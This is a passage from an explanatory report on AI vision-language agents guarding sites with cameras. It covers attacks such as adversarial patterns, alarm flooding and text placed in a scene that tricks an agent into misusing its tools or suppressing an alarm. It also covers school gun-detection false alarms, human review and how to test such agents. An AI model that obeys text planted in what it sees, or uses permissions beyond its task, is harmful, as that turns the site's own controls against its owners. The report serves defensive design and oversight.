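An attacker can also try to make the agent act when it shouldn't. At Kenwood High School, armed officers detained students after software flagged a bag of crisps, although nobody was attacking the software. Ordinary objects already cause false alarms, so someone who wanted to cause such an incident would not need to defeat a detector's defences. Printed patterns can cause more false alarms. When Wang and colleagues extended one of the older patterns they tested over the whole outfit, it produced roughly 30 detections of people who weren't there for every 100 images.

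The cost rule limits the damage from a single false alarm, but staff adapt to repeated ones. They may raise the threshold, switch off a camera's alerts or stop checking alerts closely. An attacker who triggers enough false alarms to cause any of these changes weakens the system without tampering with it.

This can work even against an operator who follows the cost rule exactly. The company with 500 cameras has 300 false alarms and about 0.9 real ones a month, and a speaker warning is worthwhile only if at least 0.2 percent of alarms are real. If someone causes another 150 false alarms a month, or five a night, the share of real alarms falls to 0.2 percent. With a few more false alarms, an agent following the rule would give no warning when the thief comes.

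That calculation wrongly treats all alarms alike. If the extra ones come from two cameras, the company should recalculate the probability for those two and leave the other 498 as they were. It should also send someone to look when there is a sudden series of false alarms, since a person may be causing them. Any change to a threshold should have a named owner and an end date, so that a setting chosen during a week of many false alarms doesn't stay in place for years.

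An attacker who deliberately sets off many alarms can also delay the VLM's check of the real one, just as a gust of wind that sets off many cameras can. Limiting how many clips each camera can have in the queue would keep one camera from delaying the rest, though it might discard footage of a real event at the camera the attacker is using.

### Doors, footage and accounts

The most serious attacks exploit the agent's own permissions. An agent may be able to unlock gates, search months of footage and send messages from the company's account. A thief has none of these permissions, but if text in a scene can influence the agent, he may be able to make it use them for him. Security engineers call a program tricked this way a confused deputy. Some of the misleading text in Chang and colleagues' robot tests was meant to make the agent use tools outside its task, which is the same kind of attack.

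A more ordinary attack is to steal a password. Someone who logs in as an administrator can open the gate or delete a recording without fooling any model, so the usual account and network protections matter as much as the choice of VLM.

Limited permissions reduce the harm from both routes. The agent at the car lot needs to view live cameras, play warnings and alert an operator. If its account can't open the gate, no text can make the agent open it, and a thief who steals the account can't open it either. An agent that searches old footage could run under a separate account that can't control anything. None of the attack studies measured how much this helps, but the argument doesn't depend on a model's accuracy. The drawback is that an agent with few permissions can do less in a real emergency, when it might need to unlock a door for firefighters, for example.

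Fixed rules for serious actions add a second limit, but they are far better at stopping an attacker from triggering a dangerous action than from suppressing an alarm. In the code for the car lot, the VLM only fills in facts such as `person_inside`, and a police call always goes to an operator. A thief who wants to be judged harmless could still use text in the scene to change a "yes" to a "no", and the code would then only log the event.

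The site can't send an operator every clip in which the detector marks a person and the VLM finds no intrusion, because those clips make up nearly all of the 30,000 triggers a month. It could send the few in which text-finding software detects writing that wasn't there the night before. That would give operators little extra work at a fence where signs rarely change, but much more at a busy loading bay.

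### Laboratory attacks and working sites

None of the experiments described here attacked a security agent guarding a real site. Wang, Zhang and Zhu and their colleagues ran detectors on simulated images or footage they had filmed themselves. Ling and colleagues used their own vehicle, and Chang and colleagues used a robot arm and edited pictures. The experiments show that the attacks are possible, but they don't show how often criminals try them.

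A site's records would be a poor guide to attacks, because a successful attack looks like any other miss in the log. After a theft without an alarm, investigators would need to check the original video for unusual clothing or new signs, which they can do only if the site has kept the video and not just the VLM's description of it.

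## Human review before, during and after an action

A person who watches the original video can catch errors that are not apparent from the VLM's description. Most of the designs described so far rely on such a person at some point, such as an operator who approves a police call or an investigator who goes through the log after a theft. The protection depends on what the reviewer sees, how much time they have, and whether the response stops when they call it off.

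### What a reviewer sees and can stop

At the car lot, an operator would typically receive a clip of the fence, the camera's location and the VLM's verdict. Gun detection companies send similar material. According to Matthews, Omnilert's notifications can include video, an enlarged image of the suspected weapon and the status of the alert. Enlarging the image makes a small object easier to see but adds no detail to a gun that is 13 pixels long. It also crops out the surroundings, which may show that the object is harmless.

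Before an action, a reviewer can stop it by withholding approval. During an action, whether an operator can stop it depends on how long it lasts. A loudspeaker warning takes about ten seconds, so it will end before an operator who needs 20 seconds to judge the clip has decided. A lock moves in about a second. A human on the loop can only correct the results of these two actions afterward, by unlocking the door or speaking to the person. A guard or a police car takes minutes to arrive, which leaves time to cancel the visit if the operator can reach the people on their way.

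A reviewer who looks at the log the next day can't change what happened, but has more time and better evidence, such as the guard's report. These later judgements can help the site check the ones operators made in 20 seconds, and can also improve the software. Security Today's *The Fast Pace of AI Innovation*, an article that promotes the monitoring company ViewScan, recommends that people review both live incidents and the images used to train the next models. This helps only if the reviewers judge for themselves. If they mostly repeat the software's outputs, the next model will be trained to repeat the old one's mistakes.

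### From 167 hours to under two

The company with 500 cameras has 30,000 triggers a month. If an operator looked at each for 20 seconds, the work would take 167 hours, about one full-time job. After the VLM removes 99 percent of the false triggers, about 300 alarms remain, which take 100 minutes to review.

Those 100 minutes are spread over the whole month, so somebody has to be available at all times. Covering the month's 720 hours takes four or five full-time employees, who would spend nearly all their time waiting. This is why companies share monitoring centres. If 100 companies of the same size used one centre, its operators would again have 30,000 clips to review each month, which would take 167 hours. But about 90 of those clips would show a real intruder, compared with one in the original 30,000.

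Averages also don't show what happens at busy moments. If a gust of wind triggers 20 clips at once for a single operator, the last one waits more than six minutes for review. The operator will probably hurry and give each clip less attention, just when a thief's clip is most likely to be missed.

### Why attention lapses

An operator who dismissed all 300 alarms without looking would be right 99.7 percent of the time. If three people shared the work equally, each would see a real intruder about once every three months. Careful watching therefore almost never finds an intruder, and experiments suggest that people get worse at it under such conditions.

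In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. The experiment is a fair model of someone watching a live camera, but less so of an operator who only looks up when a clip arrives.

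People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in 100 did. Real intruders are rarer still among the car lot's alarms, at about one in every 330.

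Some of those misses happened because people pressed the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct the answer they had just given, and most of the effect disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that with harder pictures, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers. Operators should therefore have a few seconds to undo a dismissal, but this won't help if they never noticed the man in a dark, blurred clip.

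The 30 percent figure doesn't apply directly to a car lot, because a moving person in a short clip is easier to find than a tool in a pile of objects. If it did, the operators would recognise only 0.63 of the month's 0.9 real intruders, and human review would cause more misses than both models together.

A good filter should help human review by raising the share of alarms that are real. But it also lengthens the wait between alarms, so operators turn to other work, and it gives them reason to trust the software. An operator who has seen it correctly dismiss thousands of alarms caused by tarpaulins may assume that it has handled everything important.

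Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, an official inquiry looked at how staff had responded to earlier alerts. Education Week (2022) reports that the district had responded to about 50 alerts since February over nearby police chases, none of which had ever caused a safety problem in a school. The inquiry concluded that frequent lockdowns may have "contributed to a diminished sense of vigilance". People issued the alerts in response to real events, so they were irrelevant rather than false. The inquiry had no comparison group, which is presumably why its conclusion was tentative.

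Airports deal with rare threats by inserting images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see. A monitoring centre could do the same with staged intrusions. Adding 30 staged clips to 300 alarms would raise the share that shows an intruder from 0.3 to about 9 percent and take ten extra minutes of work a month. The centre could also use the clips to measure how many intruders each operator misses. The software would have to reveal the test as soon as the operator answered, so that nobody sent a guard or called the police.

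### Why reviewers go along with the software

Reviewers can also agree too readily with a system's recommendations. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task that required watching a set of gauges. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges showed that it was wrong.

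Both errors could also happen at the car lot. If the VLM reports no intrusion, an operator who happens to have the fence on screen may watch it less closely. If the VLM reports a man with a knife, the operator may approve a police call even though the clip shows a phone. The students were not trained security staff, but trained staff have the same reason to defer to the software, which is usually right about the type of case in front of them.

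Reviewers get into the habit of dismissing alarms in some jobs and of agreeing with them in others. An operator who has just seen 300 false alarms about a fence expects the next one to be false. Someone who reviews possible guns in schools works under different pressure. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union said in The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) that if a computer reports a gun and seconds may be critical, the human evaluator "is going to err on the side of saying it's a weapon".

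As with the sample of closed alarms, the easiest way to keep the software's verdict from influencing reviewers is to show them the clip first. If a reviewer's answer differs from the software's, a second person can review the clip without seeing either answer.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

After football practice, Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting for a ride home with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software was analyzing the school's camera feeds and flagged something in his hand as a possible gun.

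Omnilert's monitoring staff verified the picture first. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*) that they forwarded it within seconds to the school district's safety team, with a short video and the camera's location. Most of the times in the table come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*. The dispatch time comes from the students' lawsuit, as reported in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

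| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police send officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

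At least six police cars arrived, and officers, many with their guns drawn, ordered the four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no gun. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that officers then showed him the picture and that "in no sort of way did that look like a gun". Omnilert's spokesman said that it still looked like one to most people, but that the company's privacy policy prevented it from releasing the image, so outsiders can't judge who is right. The safety officials correctly concluded from the alert within two minutes that there was no gun, so the mistake was avoidable.

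### The inspector general's findings

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated after several people complained about the system, and published a report the following month. According to The Baltimore Banner, the report found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag. He was holding an "unidentified item" that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle near his hip or pocket. Omnilert also cited the lighting, the colours of the bag and how he held it. The two explanations are compatible, because a detector computes its score from all the pixels in an area. Finding out which feature mattered most would require altering the image and running the software again, and none of the coverage describes such a test.

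Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal received it as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The cancellation came as a separate text. The inspector general found that a person zooming in on a student's hand on a phone screen could overlook that message. The principal said she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to the police before she noticed the cancellation. By then, officers had cleared the school grounds.

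The students, however, allege in their lawsuit that the principal overrode the cancellation, WMAR-2 News reports. The inspector general's version rests partly on the principal's own account, but if she did try to reach the safety staff, that fits an oversight better than a deliberate override. Phone records could probably settle the point. In either version, a cancelled alert led to a police response without anyone checking its status.

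The evidence on training is poor. The district told investigators that it had trained administrators and principals in person before switching the system on, but the inspector general couldn't verify this because the district had no attendance logs. The report found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, says that, according to the report, the principal had received no training on Omnilert. It also says that she told the school officer in a message that the object "might not" be a weapon. If this second-hand account is right, her doubt had been dropped by the time police responded to a report of a person with a weapon.

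The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, train senior staff and police twice a year, and have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so they all see alerts in the same format. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and that it had retrained its administrators and police partners in November.

### The dispute over bias

Some of the complaints alleged that the software flagged students of colour and disadvantaged students more than others. The inspector general found no bias. The Baltimore Banner reported that this was because the software doesn't consider race or gender and only looks at objects. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, rejects the finding. He told WMAR-2 News he believes the system would flag a Black person walking a dog on school property but not a white woman doing the same.

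Neither position has good evidence. A detector can make more errors for one group without any information about race, for instance if a dark object stands out less against a dark hand in poor light. Checking for this requires comparing how often the system wrongly flags students from different groups, relative to how often they appear on camera. Davis's claim would need the same comparison, but news reports of the investigation mention none.

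Davis also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police if Allen and his teammates had been white. No test of the software could answer this, because it is a question about people's decisions. If the account of the principal's message is accurate, two of the four groups who handled the picture that evening treated it as harmless or doubtful. A reviewer's own assumptions can influence the result most in doubtful cases like this one.

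### A cancellation that didn't bind everyone

Human review worked at Kenwood in the narrow sense that the designated reviewers saw a harmless object and cancelled the alert within two minutes, 15 minutes before the police sent anyone. The process still failed because their cancellation did not bind everyone who could act.

Under the district's rules, nobody is to take further action after a cancellation, and other staff receive alerts only "for awareness purposes". But the alert the principal received for awareness contained everything she needed to start a police response. She messaged the school officer outside Omnilert's system, so cancelling the alert in that system could not block her message.

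According to the lawsuit, an automatic cancellation notice went to the people who had received the original alert, and Omnilert also says that everyone who received the alert was notified. But the police may not have been among them. The lawsuit says the principal took a screenshot of Allen and sent it to the school officer, who forwarded it to the police. A screenshot does not update when an alert is cancelled, so whoever received it saw a possible gun and could not tell from the picture that three officials had already rejected the alert.

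One of those three officials worked with the police department, and ten other recipients belonged to it. The department therefore had the correct information 15 minutes before it sent officers, but whoever sent them apparently did not. According to WMAR-2 News, the inspector general also found that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

Officials first said the system had worked. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*, the superintendent said that a person has to verify a threat before police can respond. That was the rule, but that evening police responded to a threat that the people responsible for verifying it had rejected. Omnilert said at the time that its involvement ended when the alert was marked as resolved. By November 2026, it had told WMAR-2 News that the incident "should not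 have happened" and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

The second part of that statement is a little too strong. Reviewers can mistakenly cancel an alert for a real gun, and a principal who then sees the gun through a window must be free to call the police. A better rule would let anyone reopen a cancelled alert on new evidence, but not on the picture the reviewers already judged.

### The clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School

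Seven weeks later, on 9 December 2025, reviewers in another system made the opposite decision. ZeroEyes' software flagged a schoolboy with a clarinet in a hallway of Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, and the company's reviewers passed the alert on. The school went into lockdown, and police arrived looking for a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon held like a shouldered rifle.

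The student wore camouflage and a tactical vest for a themed dress-up day, according to the police report quoted in News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025). An officer searched classrooms and found nobody. Dispatchers then told the officer that a closer look at the image suggested a band instrument, and he found the boy among the students hiding in the band room. The boy said he hadn't realized he was holding the clarinet in a way that would cause an alert, and the police took no further action.

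ZeroEyes sends flagged images to a review centre that military and police veterans staff around the clock. According to the company's *Amos P. Godby High School First in Nation to Deploy Three-Tier Security* (2026), the centre sends out a description of the person, the type of gun and the location as little as three to five seconds after detection. A later ZeroEyes announcement (2026) more cautiously says "often in a matter of seconds". If an alert goes out after three to five seconds, the reviewer has perhaps two or three seconds to look at the image, since it takes some of that time to arrive. Baltimore County's staff took between one and two minutes to reject the picture from Kenwood.

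Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, told The Washington Post, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school." He said it was better to send police than not, and that school and police officials want an alert if there is even "a fraction of a doubt". The district declined to comment to the newspaper. A parent, Kylee Ciullo, gave News 6 a reply from the superintendent saying the safety system had worked as intended.

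In a letter to families, the principal said a student had held an instrument "as if it were a weapon", and asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have one. The letter did not mention the costume. Ciullo objected to the omission because she thought it made the alert look sillier than it was. The principal also put some of the responsibility on the boy, who by his own account was not pretending to hold a weapon.

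Alaimo's defence is partly convincing. If missing a gun could lead to many deaths, the cost rule justifies sending police at a fairly low probability. But the probability has to be high enough, and Alaimo gives no figure for it. Jacobs reports that the district, which pays $250,000 for the service, gave no figures on confirmed threats. Without knowing how many doubtful alerts the reviewers pass on and how many prove real, nobody can tell whether the policy is cautious or careless. The company had also issued a mistaken alert about a rifle in 2023, which sent a high school in Clute, Texas, into lockdown.

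The reviewers could also have sent the alert as a possible rifle, with a note that it might be something else, while a colleague kept looking at the image. Officers would still have come, but they would have known from the start that they might be looking for a child with an instrument.

The response in Florida was better than the one in Maryland in that the correction reached the officer while he was searching, even though the reviewers had failed to stop the alert. At Kenwood, in Maryland, the reviewers judged the alert correctly, but the officers apparently did not learn this before they pointed their guns at four teenagers.

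### The case for acting without review

Human review can take longer than an attack. At Antioch High School, the gunman fired ten shots in 17 seconds, Undark reports. If a camera had detected his gun at the first shot, a reviewer who needed 20 seconds would have confirmed it after the last shot. An agent acting without review could have locked the classroom doors within a second or two of detection.

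This argument is much weaker for a police call. At Kenwood, six minutes passed between the principal's report and the arrival of the first officer. A 20-second review would have lengthened that by about 6 percent. Officers may take far longer to answer a burglar alarm, so the added delay there is negligible.

Acting without review also does more harm as the number of alerts grows. If the students' lawyer is right that Baltimore County has 12 false positives a day, each of the district's 165 schools gets one about every two weeks on average. If each false positive locked the school down automatically, teachers would soon have as much reason to ignore an alert as the staff in Uvalde had.

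The other argument against review is that reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose a reviewer wrongly dismisses a share m of real threats and correctly dismisses a share c of false alarms. As before, p is the probability that an alarm is real, F is the cost of acting on a false one, and M is the loss that acting on a real one averts. Compared with acting on every alarm, review saves c × (1 − p) × F per alarm and loses m × p × M. Review is worthwhile when

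c × (1 − p) × F > m × p × M + the cost of the reviewer's time

The table uses the earlier car lot figures and assumes a rather poor reviewer, who misses 30 percent of real threats and dismisses 95 percent of false alarms. At $20 an hour, twenty seconds of the reviewer's time costs 11 cents.

| | Speaker warning | Police call |
|---|---|---|
| Saved per alarm by avoiding needless action | $0.95 | $18,943 |
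| Lost per alarm through wrong dismissals | $0.45 | $45 |
| Reviewer's time | $0.11 | $0.11 |

Even this reviewer is well worth having before a police call. Review before a speaker warning saves less than 40 cents, and that saving disappears if a needless warning costs 50 cents instead of a dollar. The calculation also omits the delay, which leaves the thief undisturbed for another 20 seconds. A site could therefore reasonably play warnings without review but require review before calling the police.

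Schools have far more to lose from a missed gun than the car lot does, but that doesn't easily change the case for reviewing alerts before calling the police. If one alert in 1,000 is real, acting on a real gun averts a loss of $10 million and the reviewer wrongly dismisses 5 percent of real guns, those dismissals cost an average of $500 per alert. Review still saves about $19,000 per alert by avoiding needless armed visits, assuming that each visit costs $20,000, as at the car lot. The result could change if alerts were real much more often, or if review delayed the response long enough for people to die. Delay carries that risk when a door needs locking, so locking is the best candidate for acting first and reviewing immediately afterwards.

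### What useful review needs

A reviewer needs enough time to make a better judgment than the software. The site should base this time on the planned response, allowing perhaps a minute before calling the police about a burglary and a few seconds for a suspected gun. It also has to decide what happens if nobody answers, because an operator may be busy with 20 other clips. At the car lot, the warning could play anyway, while an unanswered police request would go to a second operator.

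More time helps reviewers little without independent information. Two people who look at the same blurred image may both mistake a clarinet for a rifle. The staff at Lawton Chiles presumably knew it was dress-up day, which a distant reviewer couldn't tell from the picture. ZeroEyes' reviewers could have called the school office while the police were on their way, and might have learned about the costume. At the car lot, a reviewer could check a second camera or the fence sensor, or phone the manager, who may know that a salesman has gone back for his keys.

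The reviewer also needs the authority to stop the response itself. Baltimore County's safety officials could cancel the alert but could not call off a patrol car. To do that, they would have needed a direct line to the police dispatcher and an agreement that the dispatcher would act on what they said. The police might reasonably still want to check, but officers who know that three people have looked at the video and seen a bag of crisps have much less reason to arrive with their guns drawn.

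The last requirement, a cancellation that reaches every recipient, is harder to meet as the number of recipients grows. Suppose each recipient has a 95 percent chance of noticing a cancellation within ten minutes, independently of the others. The chance that all of them notice it in that time is 77 percent with five recipients and 46 percent with 15. This supports the inspector general's recommendation to review how many people get the alerts. Those who only need to be aware of an incident could receive a message after the review, so they wouldn't need a cancellation.

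Shorter lists don't solve the problem of forwarded pictures. The software could print an alert number on every image, including enlarged ones, and dispatchers could look up that number before sending officers in response to a picture. The software could also replace the image with a large "cancelled" notice on every phone that has the alert open, and call anyone who doesn't acknowledge it. A district can test these measures with a staged alert that it cancels after two minutes. Ten minutes later, it can ask each recipient, and everyone they forwarded the picture to, whether they still think there is a gun at the school.

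## Testing whether an agent can be trusted to act alone

A staged alert tests whether people can stop a response, but a site that wants to take the operator out of a decision needs evidence that the agent makes that decision well enough alone. For the speaker warning at the car lot, the site has to know how many intruders the agent warns, how many other people it warns needlessly, how much harm those needless warnings do, and whether anyone notices when an intruder ignores a warning. The fair comparison is with the site's current operators, who also make mistakes when they have 20 seconds to review a clip.

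Good results for one action don't carry over to another. Calling the police requires far stronger evidence than issuing a warning over a loudspeaker, so an agent that handles warnings well enough can still be bad at deciding when to call the police. Closing alarms without human review also needs its own test.

Results from one site don't carry over to another either. The Maryland Center for School Safety notes that what a weapon detection system can find depends heavily on its configuration. Dharma (2025) reports in *German FPTC approves iCMORE APIDS for use at airport security checkpoints* that Germany's Federal Police Technology Centre approved a program that finds prohibited items in bags, but only for one model of scanner in its certified configuration. Approval for a security agent could similarly specify the action, site, cameras, hours and software version it covers.

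### What a record without failures supports

Suppose a tester climbs the fence 60 times and the agent detects every climb. The agent may still miss some climbs in the future, since a system that misses one in 50 would detect all 60 about 30 percent of the time.

If the true failure rate is q, the chance of no failure in n independent trials is (1 − q)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5 percent:

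(1 − q)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small q the logarithm of 1 − q is about −q. The bound is therefore

q ≈ 3/n

If an agent detects all 60 climbs in a test, the result supports a recall of at least about 95 percent. To show that an agent wrongly calls the police in fewer than one decision in 10,000, a site needs about 30,000 decisions without a wrongful call.

The company with 500 cameras has 30,000 triggers a month, so it could collect that many decisions quickly. But one wrongful call per 10,000 triggers would mean three a month, compared with 0.9 real intruders. Even if the agent called the police about every intruder it detected, only 23 percent of its calls would be justified, below the 29 percent the cost rule requires. The company would need a rate below about one in 13,000, and demonstrating that would take about 40,000 decisions without a wrongful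 call.

Requiring a perfect score also rejects many good systems. This table shows how many staged climbs are needed to support a recall of 95 percent when the site allows some misses, and how often a system with a true recall of 99 percent would pass.

| Misses allowed | Climbs needed | Chance that a 99% system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

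The site has to choose a row before testing starts. If it repeats a 60-climb test until one has no misses, a system with a recall of exactly 95 percent has a 38 percent chance of passing within ten attempts.

### Trials that are not independent

If the same person climbs the same stretch of fence ten times on one clear night, the tenth climb adds little to the first. Whatever helped the agent the first time, such as a nearby lamp, is still there. Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If trials come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n trials are worth about

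n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Sixty climbs spread over six nights, with a correlation of 0.3, are worth about 16. If the agent detected all 60, that would support a recall of about 83 percent instead of 95. A record without misses also gives no information about the correlation, so the site has to guess it. It is safer to spread the climbs over many nights, climbers and parts of the fence.

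No correction can make up for conditions that never occurred during the test. The company's 30,000 decisions in July include no snow, winter fog or low December sun, and half of them may come from five cameras with a flapping tarpaulin in view. The bound then applies only to those cameras in July. Footage from one car lot has the same weakness, because another lot may have a busy pavement behind its fence.

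### From recorded footage to live use

The cheapest way to start testing is with recorded footage. An engineer plays clips from the site's own cameras through the whole system and compares its decisions with those of people who watched the clips without seeing its answers. The engineer can also use the same clips to compare two prompts or two versions of a model. But a quiet site has few recordings of real intruders, and a person in a recording can't react to a warning. The test also bypasses the live equipment, so it won't reveal faults such as an unplugged loudspeaker. If the supplier has used the same clips for training or tuning, the test will overstate how well the system performs.

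Staged intrusions test the whole system, from camera to loudspeaker, and are the only practical way to measure recall for rare threats. The site can choose the time, place and clothing for each staged climb over the fence at random, after telling the police and the neighbours. It should also stage harmless and unusual events. One colleague can play a salesman returning for his keys, and another can lie beside the fence as if he had fallen. However, actors do only what the test's designer thought of, and they know nobody will arrest them. Staged intrusions also don't measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary nights.

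Silent running fills that gap. The agent receives live video and records what it would have done, while the operators work as before without seeing its decisions. It faces real weather, traffic and backlogs, at no risk to anyone. To count wrongful police calls, reviewers need to check only the times the agent would have called. Silent running gives much weaker evidence of recall. If the company ran it for a year and the agent detected all 12 intruders, that would support only the claim that its recall is at least 78 percent.

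In attack testing, someone deliberately tries to defeat the agent, for example with signs, patterned clothing, a stolen password or a flood of false alarms. The tester should know how the defences work, because attacks designed against a particular defence can succeed far more often. The 3/n rule doesn't apply here, because an attacker doesn't choose methods at random and will repeat one that works. Fifty failed attempts are evidence only about the methods tried, and a thief may be able to use any method that succeeds every night.

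The last test is limited live use, in which the site lets the agent take one action at one lot during certain hours, with an operator who can silence it. Only this test can show how people react, including whether they leave and whether the neighbours complain, but it is too small to establish that a harm is rare. If the lot has ten of the company's 500 cameras and a proportional share of the alarms, the agent will play about six needless warnings a month. After three months and 18 such warnings without a complaint, the true complaint rate could still be as high as 15 percent.

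The company also needs to be able to return to human approval during the trial. If it has already cancelled its contract with the monitoring centre, switching the agent off leaves nobody watching. The company can rehearse the return by handing the lot back to the operators on an ordinary night, without notice, and timing how long they take to pick up the first alarm.

### What the British i-LIDS tests measured

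From 2006 the British government tested video analytics with i-LIDS, the Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems. The Home Office's *The i-LIDS User Guide* (2011) describes scenarios that include abandoned bags, parked vehicles and people in a "sterile zone", a strip between two security fences where nobody should be. The sterile-zone scenario is the closest to the car lot at night. According to the since-withdrawn government guidance *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems*, each set of event-detection footage lasts about 24 hours and comes from two or three camera views.

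Actors performed some of the events. Developers received two sets of footage, and the government kept a third one private for the official test, so that nobody could train on it. A system had ten seconds from the start of an event to raise an alarm. Its score combined recall, r, with precision, p:

F1 = (α + 1) × r × p / (r + α × p)

A higher α gives recall more weight. The Home Office set α higher for systems that only started a recording than for systems that alerted an operator, because false alarms matter less when someone reviews the recordings later. It did not publish the pass marks.

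A high score was a poor guide to the number of false alarms at a working site. The formula used precision measured on footage in which actors staged intrusions far more often than they occur at a car lot. The rule of three also applies to time, so a system with no false alarms in 24 hours of footage could still average up to three per camera per day. Across 500 cameras, that would be 1,500 a day, more than the 1,000 triggers in the running example.

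Manufacturers also tuned their systems to each camera view in the test, a step that a hurried installer might skip at a real site. An alarm didn't have to identify the kind of event. The Home Office assumed that a human controller would deal with each live alert, so passing the test was never evidence that software could act alone.

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), a British government body, has shut down the i-LIDS testing programme and planned to consult on a replacement until April 2025, according to BRE Group's *CPNI Video Analytics Scheme*. A supplier that still advertises an i-LIDS pass is citing an old result, possibly for software it has since replaced.

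### IEC 62676-6 and its limits

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes international standards for electrical equipment, published a standard for testing and grading video analytics in February 2026. IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), numbered 62676-6, has test sequences for ten functions:

- moving, unattended and removed objects
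- line crossing, intrusion, movement in the wrong direction and loitering
- counts of people or vehicles, crowd density and the classification of objects

The standard also grades the difficulty of the conditions, such as night, poor light, a shaking camera or a partly hidden target, so a buyer can ask for results at night in wind instead of an average over easy and hard scenes. Some of the i-LIDS scenarios appear as examples in its annexes. IEC doesn't certify products itself, so a buyer also has to ask which independent body ran the tests and on what footage.

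The ten functions suit detectors and fixed rules better than an agent built on a VLM. A customer can write a new question for a VLM at any time, and no test sequence prepared in advance will match it. The standard devotes less than one of its 224 pages to "newer learning technology". It covers "video description data", but this means structured records of objects and events, and testing them would not reveal whether a written description includes a knife that wasn't there. None of the ten functions involves choosing whether to issue a warning, send a guard or call the police.

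Other schemes cover different parts of the system. BS 8418 is a British standard for detector-activated cameras. BSI's *CCTV remote monitoring standard is published* describes how an operator evaluates the images and can request an emergency response. Auditors from NSI, a British inspection body, check installations against the 2021 edition of BS 8418 using NSI's *Marking table for installation and maintenance of detector activated video surveillance systems* (2021). A good installation doesn't show that a model interprets the images correctly.

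NPSA also runs a certification called CAPSS, which SecurityWorldMarket's *Synectics awarded CAPSS certification from NPSA* (2026) describes as independent verification of a surveillance platform's cyber resilience. CAPSS is relevant to stolen passwords but not to recall. Some suppliers also hold certificates for how they manage AI, but Professional Security's *When cameras learn to think* rightly warns that it is still necessary to ask how a supplier validates outputs and controls updates.

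A site that buys a VLM agent therefore has to run its own tests of the agent's descriptions and choice of response. To test the descriptions, reviewers can compare a few hundred with the clips and mark every statement the footage doesn't support, counting invented weapons separately.

An engineer can check every case if fixed code chooses the response, but only a sample of scenes if a language model does. In the car lot's code, suppose the VLM can answer "yes", "no" or "unclear" about a weapon, a theft and a person inside the lot. The lot is open or closed, and a warning has not played, has just played or played more than a minute ago. That makes 162 combinations, which an engineer could list in an afternoon. The engineer would then find a fault. During opening hours, if the VLM is sure that a man is in the lot and not stealing anything but unsure whether he has a gun, the code only logs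 the event.

### An assurance case for the speaker warning

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Here the claim is that while this car lot is closed, the agent may play one approved warning per incident without an operator's approval. The table divides the claim into parts and lists the evidence that would defeat each one.

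| Part of the claim | Supporting evidence | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent warns at least 95% of intruders | 93 staged climbs in varied conditions, with at most one miss | A second miss |
| It plays fewer than nine needless warnings a month on average | Silent running in more than one season | A 95% upper bound above nine |
| A needless warning does little harm | Polite fixed wording and a volume check at the nearest house | An injury, or repeated complaints from neighbours |
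| Warnings make people leave sooner | Nights with the loudspeaker on or off at random | No difference between the nights |
| An operator hears about anyone who stays | Staged climbers who ignore the warning | An alert that arrives late or not at all |
| The agent can't take stronger action alone | Attempts to open the gate and call the police from its account | One attempt that succeeds |

The limit of nine needless warnings a month comes from the cost rule. With 0.9 real alarms a month, warnings are worthwhile up to about 450 false alarms a month across the company's 500 cameras, and the lot has ten of those cameras. If the agent would have played six needless warnings in a month of silent running, the long-run average could still be nearly 12, so one month is too short. Eighteen in three months would put the upper bound at 8.9, which is only just under the limit, and three months cover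 a single season. Seventy-two in a year would lower the bound to 7.3. These bounds treat the warnings as independent, so they would be less reliable if a tarpaulin caused ten warnings in one week.

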